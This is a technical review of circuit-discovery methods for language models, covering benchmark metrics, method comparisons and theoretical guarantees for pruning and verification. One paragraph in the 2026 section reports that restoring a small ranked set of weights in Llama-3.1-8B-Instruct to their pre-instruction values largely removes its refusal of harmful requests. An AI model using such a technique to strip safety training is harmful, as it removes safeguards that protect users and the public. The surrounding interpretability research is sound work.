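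The choice of score can affect the circuit more than the choice of task. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Consistency across inputs therefore doesn't show that a ranking is correct, because a method can make the same mistakes on every input.

### What a dataset-wide ranking can claim

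If mechanisms differ between inputs, the ranking of edges by average score depends on how often each kind of input appears. Suppose 90% of the prompts use one template and 10% use another. An edge that affects only the first template, with an effect of 0.2, has an average score of 0.18. An edge that affects only the second, with an effect of 1, has an average score of 0.1. With equal numbers of prompts, the averages become 0.1 and 0.5, so the order reverses even though the model hasn't changed.

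If the scores are accurate, we can still use such a ranking to predict how much removing each edge would change the average metric on data with the same mix of prompts. It can't show that the top edges work together on any one input, or that a low-ranked edge is unimportant on a particular input. A stronger claim requires a separate ranking for each template. An edge that ranks high in all of them is a better candidate for a shared mechanism than one that ranks high only in the average. Even then, unrelated tasks may also need that edge, and the model may not use it on a new template.

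## How the measures compare in benchmark tests

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a new method, and each paper uses its own tasks, circuit sizes and baselines. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to test all methods in the same way. Researchers submit a score for every edge or component. MIB then keeps the top scorers at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and computes each circuit's faithfulness, again defined as (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated). The metric m is the logit of the right answer to the original input minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual. With every edge ablated, the network in effect processes the counterfactual, so m_ablated is usually negative. If m_full is 3 and m_ablated is −3, a circuit with m = 0 has a faithfulness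 of 0.5, even though it gives both answers the same logit.

### CPR and CMD

Each method produces a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and two areas summarise the curve. If p₁, p₂, … are the circuit sizes as fractions of the network and f₁, f₂, … the faithfulness at each size, then, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, write it out,

CPR = sum over i of (p_(i+1) − p_i) × (f_i + f_(i+1)) / 2.

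CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so we can use the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f, as long as the curve doesn't cross 1 between two sizes. Here are two invented curves with only four sizes:

| Circuit size | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.44 |

For A, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.84, and the CMD is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.06. B scores better on CPR and worse on CMD because half of its network produces twice the full model's effect. Mueller and colleagues included both metrics because researchers use "circuit" to mean either the subgraph that makes the model do the task well or the smallest subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures.

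CMD is the total area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1. CPR minus 1 is the part of that area above the line minus the part below it, because the full range of circuit sizes has a width of almost exactly 1. For any one set of circuits, CMD is therefore at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. The published results for EAP-IG on GPT-2 are a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so they must come from different selections of edges, most likely those with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

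Both areas also give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges account for half of the total, while those with up to 1% account for less than a hundredth. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of 0.014. The difference between a CMD of 0.02 and one of 0.03 therefore provides almost no information about circuits of the size that researchers usually want to interpret.

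### Tasks and models

The benchmark's four kinds of task are the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and easy and hard sets of school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues use only the combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves twelve if addition and subtraction count separately.

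Each task has a public and a private test set. The private sentences for the indirect-object task contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Test sets range from 1,000 pairs for indirect objects to 50 for multiple choice, so small differences on multiple choice could easily be noise.

When the benchmark measures circuit size, it counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. This puts node scores at a disadvantage, because selecting a node also adds edges that the task doesn't need. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, plain attribution patching had a CPR of 1.20 for edges but only 0.28 for nodes.

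Faithfulness has no obvious upper limit, so Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model, an InterpBench model they trained to contain a known circuit. They can score a ranking on this model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

### Results on the indirect-object task

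| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Llama-3.1 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | – | 0.28 |

A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.75 because half of a network's edges, chosen at random, recover almost none of the behaviour. If faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50% and rises in a straight line to 1 at 100%, CMD is almost exactly 0.75. A higher value, such as the 0.83 for information flow routes on Llama-3.1, requires circuits that are further from the full model than a network with every edge ablated. The faithfulness of these circuits must be either below 0, which means they favour the counterfactual's answer more than the fully ablated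 network does, or above 2, which means they overshoot the full model by more than the whole effect of ablating every edge.

This poor result fits the method's design, since its scores are local and don't use the counterfactual, on which the whole test depends.

The results for exact edge patching are harder to explain. It was the best method on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. Exact patching has no approximation error, so the problem must be that the effect of removing a single edge describes the intact network and not a small circuit. Redundancy may be part of the cause, since interpolation can give interchangeable edges some credit and exact patching can't. It can't be the full explanation, because plain EAP can't give them credit either and still did much better than exact patching.

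Exact patching is also too slow for the larger models, which is why the table has no figure for Llama-3.1.

### Recovering a known circuit

The methods rank quite differently by AUROC. Information flow routes do as well as EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, while exact patching does worse than chance. To see how this can happen, suppose a network has ten edges, four of which form the known circuit. Edges 1 and 2 form a path that carries 90% of the effect, and edges 3 and 4 form one that carries the other 10%.

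| Ranking | AUROC | Faithfulness with three edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, then the six irrelevant edges, then 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 1, 3, 4, then the six irrelevant edges, then 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

AUROC treats all edges in the circuit as equally important, but faithfulness depends on how much of the effect the circuit preserves, so a single missing edge can make an otherwise correct circuit unfaithful. The two tests also differ when edges are redundant. If either of two edges is enough to produce the effect, a circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful, but ranking the other near the bottom lowers AUROC.

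None of this would push a sensible score far below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.28 means that edges in the circuit usually rank below edges outside it, which could happen if the ranking is signed and removing many of the circuit's edges raises the metric. Reversing the order would give 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods. Those methods estimate the same effects that exact patching measures, so 0.28 is weak evidence that removal effects are bad at finding circuits.

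The test is also small, using a single model trained to contain its circuit. The random ranking's score differed from its expected value by 0.06, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.73 is meaningless and the gap between 0.71 and 0.81 is uncertain. Information flow routes may also score higher in such a model than in an ordinary one if fewer components are active for reasons unrelated to the task.

### The 2025 shared task

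*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Nikankin and colleagues' entry filters out edges whose scores change sign between resamples and selects edges with an integer program. It had a CMD of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG had 0.14.

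Another team scored entire paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked well on indirect object identification in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. In Qwen-2.5, however, the method had a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35, not much better than a random ranking.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, combined existing scores, on the theory that different methods make different mistakes. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, then recovers a sign for each mask, because a mask value shows only whether to keep an edge and not whether it helps or hurts. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. On the private test sets, the results were:

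| Method | CPR, GPT-2, indirect object | CPR, Qwen-2.5, indirect object | CPR, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Mondorf and colleagues describe the gains from parallel averaging as consistent, but on these private test sets it has the same average CPR as EAP-IG. The hybrid raised CPR in all three cases, with most of the gain on indirect objects in GPT-2. Its average CMD is no lower than that of EAP-IG alone, so it didn't bring the circuits closer to the full model. They also tried combining information flow routes with the other methods, but dropped them because the results were clearly weaker.

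Arad and colleagues' tables make the entries look slightly better than this because they compare the entries' private scores with baseline figures that match the published ones for the public test sets. EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 on the three combinations in the public sets, and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 in the private sets. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They didn't compare running times.

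### New leaders in 2026

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking that has to work at every circuit size. At each training step, it draws a random budget k, gives the components soft masks that add up to k, and adjusts the scores to maximize the logit difference.

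This objective is almost the same as CPR, which explains both the size of the lead and its main weakness. Because of how the two areas are related, circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, several times worse than a random ranking. These circuits leave out much of what opposes the right answer, so they are a poor account of how the full model produces its logits.

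Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshooting and favours large circuits, so they add a measure called compactness. It measures how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 1% to 2% of the network therefore counts as much as the range from 50% to 100%, and overshooting doesn't raise the score. On this measure their method lost most of its lead, and was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on how they divided the network.

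They also tested the scores outside the benchmark by ranking groups of weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, and restoring the top 1% to their values before instruction training. The model's score on a test of harmful answers rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Restoring the top 1% as ranked by a version of integrated gradients, computed for the same objective, raised the harmful-answer score to 59.5 and did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. These results add to the evidence from CPR that learned scores can find the right parts.

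*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which takes the opposite approach to training by ablating the selected components instead of everything else. It looks for the set whose removal reduces the metric most. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, which lets it find components that matter only in combination, such as a head and its backup. The paper compares a single untuned run of JuntaLearner, scoring heads and MLP layers, with the Matryoshka Attribution circuits released by Arora, Acharya and colleagues. Across MIB's twelve combinations, the average CMD works out at 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution, though Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly from overshooting. Both CMDs are well above the average of about 0.07 for EAP-IG, but this comparison is loose because EAP-IG was scored on edges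 rather than components.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three measures, of which faithfulness is the usual one. "Kill" is the effect of removing the circuit, as a share of the effect of ablating all the heads. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that removing the same heads does to other tasks. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, counting values above 1 as 1.

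| Ranking of heads | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute value | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Exact patching does about as well as the new method, JuntaLearner, in these tests, but only if the ranking keeps the sign of the scores. This is despite exact patching's failure with edges in Qwen-2.5. JuntaLearner may have a small advantage because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings by their scores on these same five tasks. Its practical benefit is speed on large models. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, compared with 97 for exact patching, but it was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

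EAP-IG, which beat EAP on most edge-level tests, comes last in this table. In Qwen3, its signed ranking had a kill score among the best on four of the five tasks, but a negative net score on three. The same heads ranked at the top for different tasks, so removing them damaged the model's performance generally.

### How the test favours matching scores

Each of these evaluations ablates something, and a score that uses the same ablation starts with an advantage. The three-edge network, y = 5a + 1b + 2c, makes this easy to see. Zero ablation gives b the highest score, while counterfactual ablation gives it to c. Keeping one edge gives the following results:

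| Edge kept | Faithfulness with counterfactual ablation | Faithfulness with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0.83 |
| c | 1 | 0.17 |

Each score does best on the test that uses its own ablation. MIB always ablates with counterfactual activations, and its results for EAP show this pattern. On indirect objects in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its scores used counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. On AUROC, which doesn't require any ablation during the test, the counterfactual version came last with 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. Those gaps are small for such a noisy test, but counterfactual scores no longer have a large advantage. Mueller and colleagues' finding that counterfactual patching outperforms the alternatives is therefore partly a result of how they test. The advantage in CMD was also much smaller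 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where the three versions had CMDs of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

The results also depend on what the test ablates. Matryoshka Attribution trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit itself, as the kill test does. Across the fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default in eight, and JuntaLearner had a higher kill score in twelve. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives.

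Researchers have not agreed on which ablation a test should use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for mean ablation because it yields much more complete circuits than activation patching does. This makes sense, since under mean ablation the circuit has to supply even the information that the original and counterfactual inputs share. The paper concedes that its test is weaker than causal scrubbing, which places stricter conditions on the replacement activations. For now, a benchmark result measures how well a score finds circuits under one particular ablation. Seth and colleagues therefore report several diagnostics instead of a single number.

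### Missing baselines

MIB's published baselines include neither weight magnitude nor circuit flow, and neither the shared task nor the two 2026 papers added them. Seth and colleagues' toolkit of thirteen discovery algorithms also lacks both. The nearest direct comparisons are on other kinds of model. Flow did better than magnitude in Dang and colleagues' pruning of probabilistic circuits, and magnitude did worse than a score based on the output when virtual weights were deleted from a one-layer transformer.

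Weight magnitude would be fairly easy to add to the benchmark, which needs only one number per edge. The size of the product of two components' matrices could stand in for the missing edge weight. Circuit flow isn't defined for any of the benchmark's models because their weights aren't probabilities. Testing it there would require a substitute definition, and the result would be evidence about the substitute rather than circuit flow itself.

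## Which guarantees hold outside probabilistic circuits

To use something like circuit flow in an ordinary network, we first need to know whether its guarantee would still hold there. The bound by Dang and colleagues limits how much likelihood a probabilistic circuit can lose when we delete a set of edges. Its proof relies on three properties:

1. The output is a sum of products. Deleting an edge removes the terms that contain it and leaves the other terms in place.
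2. No term is negative. The terms that use an edge therefore make up a share of the output between 0 and 1, and deleting several edges can't remove more than the sum of their shares.
3. The loss is the logarithm of the output, so it depends only on the share that is left.

The weights entering a sum unit must also add up to 1, but the proof needs this only to show that renormalising never shrinks a surviving term.

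A language model also outputs probabilities, and its training loss is also the logarithm of one of them. But the probabilities appear only in the last step:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens.

Leaving aside the final normalisation layer, each logit is a sum of positive and negative contributions. The softmax exponentiates this sum, so each contribution multiplies the token's unnormalised probability instead of adding to it. Earlier activations and weights aren't probabilities, and many are negative. Attention weights come closest because they are non-negative and add up to 1, but the vectors they average have both positive and negative entries, and the weights change with the queries and keys.

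A weaker bound does hold for the last step. Suppose an edge leads directly to the output and adds an amount c to each token's logit, where c varies by token. If we remove the edge and keep the final normalisation fixed, no token's log-probability can change by more than the largest c minus the smallest. For example, if c ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, the limit is 0.4. The bound doesn't cover edges that act through other components, which make up most of the graph.

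### Three counterexamples

The bound on direct edges, the examples below and the result for non-negative networks are original to this report and short enough to check by hand.

In the first example, a unit receives contributions of 10, −9 and 0.5, which partly cancel and add up to 1.5. The last contribution is only 2.6% of the absolute total of 19.5, but removing it lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, a loss of one third. The fractional loss is 13 times the contribution's share because the absolute total is 13 times the output. This ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the second contribution were −10.4, the output would be 0.1, and removing the last contribution would make it negative.

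A unit can also output 0 and still depend on its inputs. For example, ReLU(1 − 2) is 0, so any score that divides a unit's output among its inputs gives both edges 0. Yet removing the edge that contributes −2 raises the output to 1. In a probabilistic circuit, deleting an edge can only remove terms, but here it creates a new signal that can affect every later unit. A bound for ordinary networks would have to cover paths that were inactive on the original input.

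In attention, a contribution has no fixed share, because its effect on a token's weight depends on the other contributions to the scores. Suppose two tokens have equal attention scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. An edge that adds ln 9 to the first token's score multiplies that token's softmax term by nine and raises its weight to 0.9. A second edge that also adds ln 9 to that score raises the weight only to 81/82, or about 0.988.

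| Edges removed | Weight on the first token | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.988 | – |
| Either one | 0.900 | 0.088 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.488 |

Removing both edges does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The flow proof bounds the damage from removing a set of edges by the sum of their flows, but here even the sum of the exact single-removal effects is not an upper bound.

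### Networks with non-negative weights

The bound does carry over to a ReLU network whose weights and inputs are all non-negative and that has no biases. No unit's total can fall below 0, so the ReLUs never change anything, and each output is

y = sum over all paths of (input × product of the weights along the path).

Every term is non-negative. Define the flow F_e(x) of an edge e as the share of y that comes from paths through e. We can compute it with one backward pass, using the rule from relevance propagation and starting with 1 at the output. If we delete a set of edges whose flows add up to s(x), we lose every path that uses at least one of them, so

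(y − y after deletion) / y ≤ s(x).

Deleting a single edge causes a loss exactly equal to its flow. The earlier two-path network, y = 0.1 × ReLU(5x₁) + 2 × ReLU(x₂), is an example. When both inputs are 1, each edge on the first path has a flow of 0.2. The bound on the loss from deleting both edges is 0.4, but the actual loss is 0.2 because they lie on the same path.

This result has limited use because it concerns zero ablation and requires ReLUs that never change their inputs, which makes the network linear. A single negative bias can make the result fail. In the AND network, y = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = b = 1, each edge supplies half of the positive input, but removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

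The bound also limits the relative loss of each output separately, so a small loss can still erase the difference between two outputs. If the right answer has an output of 10 and the wrong one 9.9, a 1% loss in the first removes the margin. Deletion can't raise any output in such a network, so the right answer stays ahead as long as (1 − s) times its original output exceeds the runner-up's, where s is the summed flow for the right answer.

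### Coresets of edges

The closest result for trained networks with weights of both signs comes from Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*. A coreset is a small weighted subset that approximates a larger set for some purpose. Here the set consists of the edges into a unit, and the purpose is to reproduce the unit's total. The method, CoreNet, works on fully connected ReLU networks:

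1. Run a sample of inputs through the network and store the activations.
2. For each unit, separate the incoming edges with positive weights from those with negative weights.
3. Within each group, compute every edge's relative importance on each input, g_j(x) = w_j a_j(x) / sum over k of w_k a_k(x), where a_j is the activation of the sending unit.
4. Take the edge's largest value over the sample as its sensitivity, s_j.
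5. Draw m edges from the group with replacement, choosing edge j with probability q_j = s_j / S, where S is the sum of the sensitivities.
6. Each time the method draws edge j, add w_j / (m × q_j) to its new weight. Edges that it never draws disappear.

Step 6 keeps the expected total equal to the original one. Sampling by sensitivity also limits how much any single draw can contribute. On an input x from the sample, one draw of edge j adds a fraction g_j(x) / (m × q_j) of the original total. This fraction is at most S/m because g_j(x) can't exceed s_j. A sum of many small random amounts tends to stay close to its expected value.

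Using the maximum also avoids a weakness of average flow, which can undervalue an edge that only a few inputs depend on.

#### The price of cancellation

Separating positive and negative weights makes the shares behave as they do in a probabilistic circuit. Within each group, they are non-negative and add up to 1. But the unit's output is the difference between the two groups. With contributions of 10, −9 and 0.5, the groups add up to 10.5 and 9. If we know each total to within 1%, the errors can be as large as 0.105 and 0.09. Together they make 0.195, which is 13% of the output of 1.5. The factor of 13 is the ratio from the first counterexample, which Baykal and colleagues write as

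Δ(x) = sum of |w_k a_k(x)| / |sum of w_k a_k(x)|.

The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so a ratio of 13 requires 13², or 169, times as many draws. Later layers can amplify the error again. The main theorem therefore multiplies estimates of Δ for all the layers from ℓ to the output. If D_ℓ is this product, the number of remaining edges is at most

sum over layers ℓ and units i of (⌈32 × (L − 1)² × D_ℓ² × S_i × K × ln(8η/δ) / ε²⌉ + 1),

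where L is the number of layers including the input, η the number of units after the input, and S_i the summed sensitivities of the edges into unit i. With probability at least 1 − δ, every output on a new random input is then within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value.

The guarantee assumes that each edge comes within a factor K of its greatest relative importance reasonably often, and that extreme values of Δ are exponentially rare. Without the first assumption, a small sample could miss an edge that matters only on very rare inputs. Both assumptions concern inputs from the same distribution as the sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover unusual or adversarial inputs.

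The theorem shows which quantities matter, but its constants are much too large for practical use. For a small network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the safety margin in the estimate of Δ is alone about 130. Even in the most favourable case, the formula allows about 80 million edges into each output unit, which has only 100. The networks in the experiments had two to five hidden layers of 100 to 1,000 units, so any compression there must have come from far smaller samples than the theorem requires.

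The sampling rule itself worked well in those experiments. With little loss of accuracy, CoreNet reduced networks trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images to about 15% of their size, and networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs to about 50%. It outperformed uniform sampling, low-rank approximation and sampling rules based on matrix norms.

A coreset also differs from the circuits in earlier sections because its edges have new weights. Suppose 100 edges each contribute 1 and the method keeps 20 of them. With their new weights, the 20 edges contribute 5 each on average, which preserves the total of 100. With their original weights, the same 20 edges contribute only 20. The guarantee therefore covers the reweighted network, not the circuit left after ablating the other edges.

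#### Guarantees for every input

Mussay, Braverman and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a data distribution. They select neurons rather than edges, and first prove that the most natural goal, a small relative error on every input within a given distance of zero, can't be guaranteed. For any n, there is a layer of n ReLU neurons for which every smaller weighted selection has a relative error of at least 100% on some such input. This happens whenever each neuron has an input on which it alone is active, because removing that neuron changes a positive output to 0.

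They therefore limit the absolute error instead. A neuron's score is

outgoing weight × φ(β × length of its incoming weight vector),

where φ is the activation function and β the greatest length an input may have. This is the largest contribution the neuron could make to the next unit. With enough draws in proportion to this score, the error is at most ε for every allowed input. When several units in the next layer share the same neurons, the method uses the largest outgoing weight. Corollaries extend the result to weights of both signs.

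For ReLU, this is a score based on weight magnitude that doesn't change when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled. In the two-path network, it gives the hidden units scores of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and 1 × 2 = 2, the same as synaptic flow. But like other weight-based scores, it does not depend on how active the neuron is on real data. An absolute error of ε can also exceed the whole output if the contributions almost cancel.

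*Pruning Neural Networks via Coresets and Convex Geometry* (Tukan, Mualem and Maalouf, 2022) recovers a relative guarantee for all inputs, but its size depends on a measure of how unevenly an input can divide the neurons into active and inactive ones. The measure is infinite for weight vectors spread evenly over a sphere, where an input can activate one neuron alone. The method avoids the impossibility result by excluding such networks. On image classification, it removed 62% of ResNet50 with a 1.09% drop in accuracy.

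| | Selects | Inputs covered | Error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baykal and colleagues | Edges | Random inputs like the sample | Relative | Little cancellation, no edges that matter only on rare inputs |
| Mussay and colleagues | Neurons | All inputs up to a given length | Absolute | Weight vectors of limited length |
| Tukan and colleagues | Neurons | All inputs | Relative | Finite complexity measure |

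### Probabilistic neural circuits

Some models are partway between probabilistic circuits and ordinary networks. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) puts the variables in a partial order and uses a neural network to compute each sum unit's weights from earlier variables. The weights are still between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Because they depend on other variables, fewer exact computations remain efficient. For example, the model can sum out a group of variables quickly only if none of the remaining variables depends on them.

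We can infer from this definition that the flow bound still holds for a complete example if we delete some edges and only renormalise the remaining weights. The earlier variables in a complete example have known values, so each neural network outputs a fixed set of weights. The likelihood is then again a sum of non-negative products, and the original proof applies.

However, keeping the other weights unchanged may take an extra step. In the layered version of the model, the neural network takes the values of other units as input, so deleting an edge in one part can change the weights in another. For example, removing an edge into a query changes the attention weights. A flow bound is therefore compatible with input-dependent weights only if the deletion doesn't change the remaining weights.

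### Why a fixed total is not a bound

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both produce scores that add up to a fixed total. This makes them look like flow, but a fixed total doesn't limit the effect of removing any particular edge. An AND network with 100 inputs shows how large the gap can be:

y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀ − 99),

with every unit at 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Integrated gradients give each edge a score of 0.01, and the scores add up to y = 1, as completeness requires. Removing any single edge lowers y to 0. An edge with 1% of the total score can therefore carry the entire output, while an edge with a flow of 1% in a probabilistic circuit carries exactly 1% of the likelihood.

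Scores can also be too high, as in the OR network. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of replacing all the edges at once, but circuit discovery depends on the effect of replacing some of them.

### Certifying that a selection is stable

Another kind of guarantee concerns the selection rather than the effect of removal. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask whether a component would stay in the circuit if we changed a few examples in the dataset. Their method deletes each example at random with probability p, runs any circuit discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It accepts a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, rejects one that is absent from more than τ, and leaves the others undecided. The certificate covers up to

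r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

added, deleted or replaced examples.

The formula holds because the run is the same as it would have been without the changes if the random deletion removes all r affected examples. This happens with probability p^r, so the changes can lower a component's chance of selection by at most 1 − p^r. A component whose chance started above τ stays above ½ if p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the guarantee covers up to four changes.

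This argument shows only that a majority of runs would still select the component. Under the paper's stronger theorem, the decision itself would also stay the same. But a component whose chance of selection fell from just above τ to just below it would become undecided.

The method treats the discovery algorithm as a black box, so it works on language models. With EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. For image models, accuracy rose by up to 56% on data unlike the original dataset. These gains suggest that unstable components are often unnecessary, but the certificate doesn't show that a circuit is faithful. For example, ranking edges by weight magnitude would be certified for any number of changes to the dataset, because it doesn't use the dataset.

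### Verifying a circuit

Formal verification can prove that a circuit behaves like the full network over a continuous range of inputs. A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the region violates the condition. It does this by computing limits on what each unit can output anywhere in the region, and by splitting the problem into cases where the limits are too loose. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this to circuits through two definitions:

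- A circuit has input robustness if its output differs from the full network's by at most δ for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples, with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values such as 0.
- It has patching robustness if, on each chosen example, the difference stays within δ when the outside components take the activations they would have on any input in a region. This replaces the single counterfactual of most experiments with infinitely many.

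The check for the first property combines the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. The check for the second property gives the two parts separate inputs, and the full network supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit.

The search is greedy, like ACDC's, but tests differently whether the circuit remains faithful. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests sampled inputs with one that requires a proof. They used small image models. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft). The robustness column gives the share of circuits that met the condition over the whole region.

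| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robustness, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits are robust in 100% of cases by construction, so that figure isn't an experimental finding. The experiments showed that most sampled circuits failed and that fixing this took only about one to three extra components on average. The sampled search took less than half a second in every case.

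The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits from zero and mean ablation held over the whole region. The verified circuits were about the same size or, on MNIST, smaller (17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2).

#### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit that keeps the whole network is perfectly faithful, so a useful guarantee also has to address the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality. They illustrate them with a network that combines six components by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The repeated components cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

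| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of the first kind is v₁ to v₅, but that set is also locally minimal.)

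In the second example, removing v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, so single removals make both seem necessary. But their effects cancel, so we can remove both together without changing the output.

Circuits with stronger minimality guarantees take more work to find. For a network of n components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about log₂ n faithfulness checks. A single greedy pass takes n checks and guarantees only that one of the circuits it visits is quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed takes up to about n² checks and gives a locally minimal circuit. With 1,000 components, these searches take roughly 10, 1,000 and up to a million checks, respectively, and each check may require a proof.

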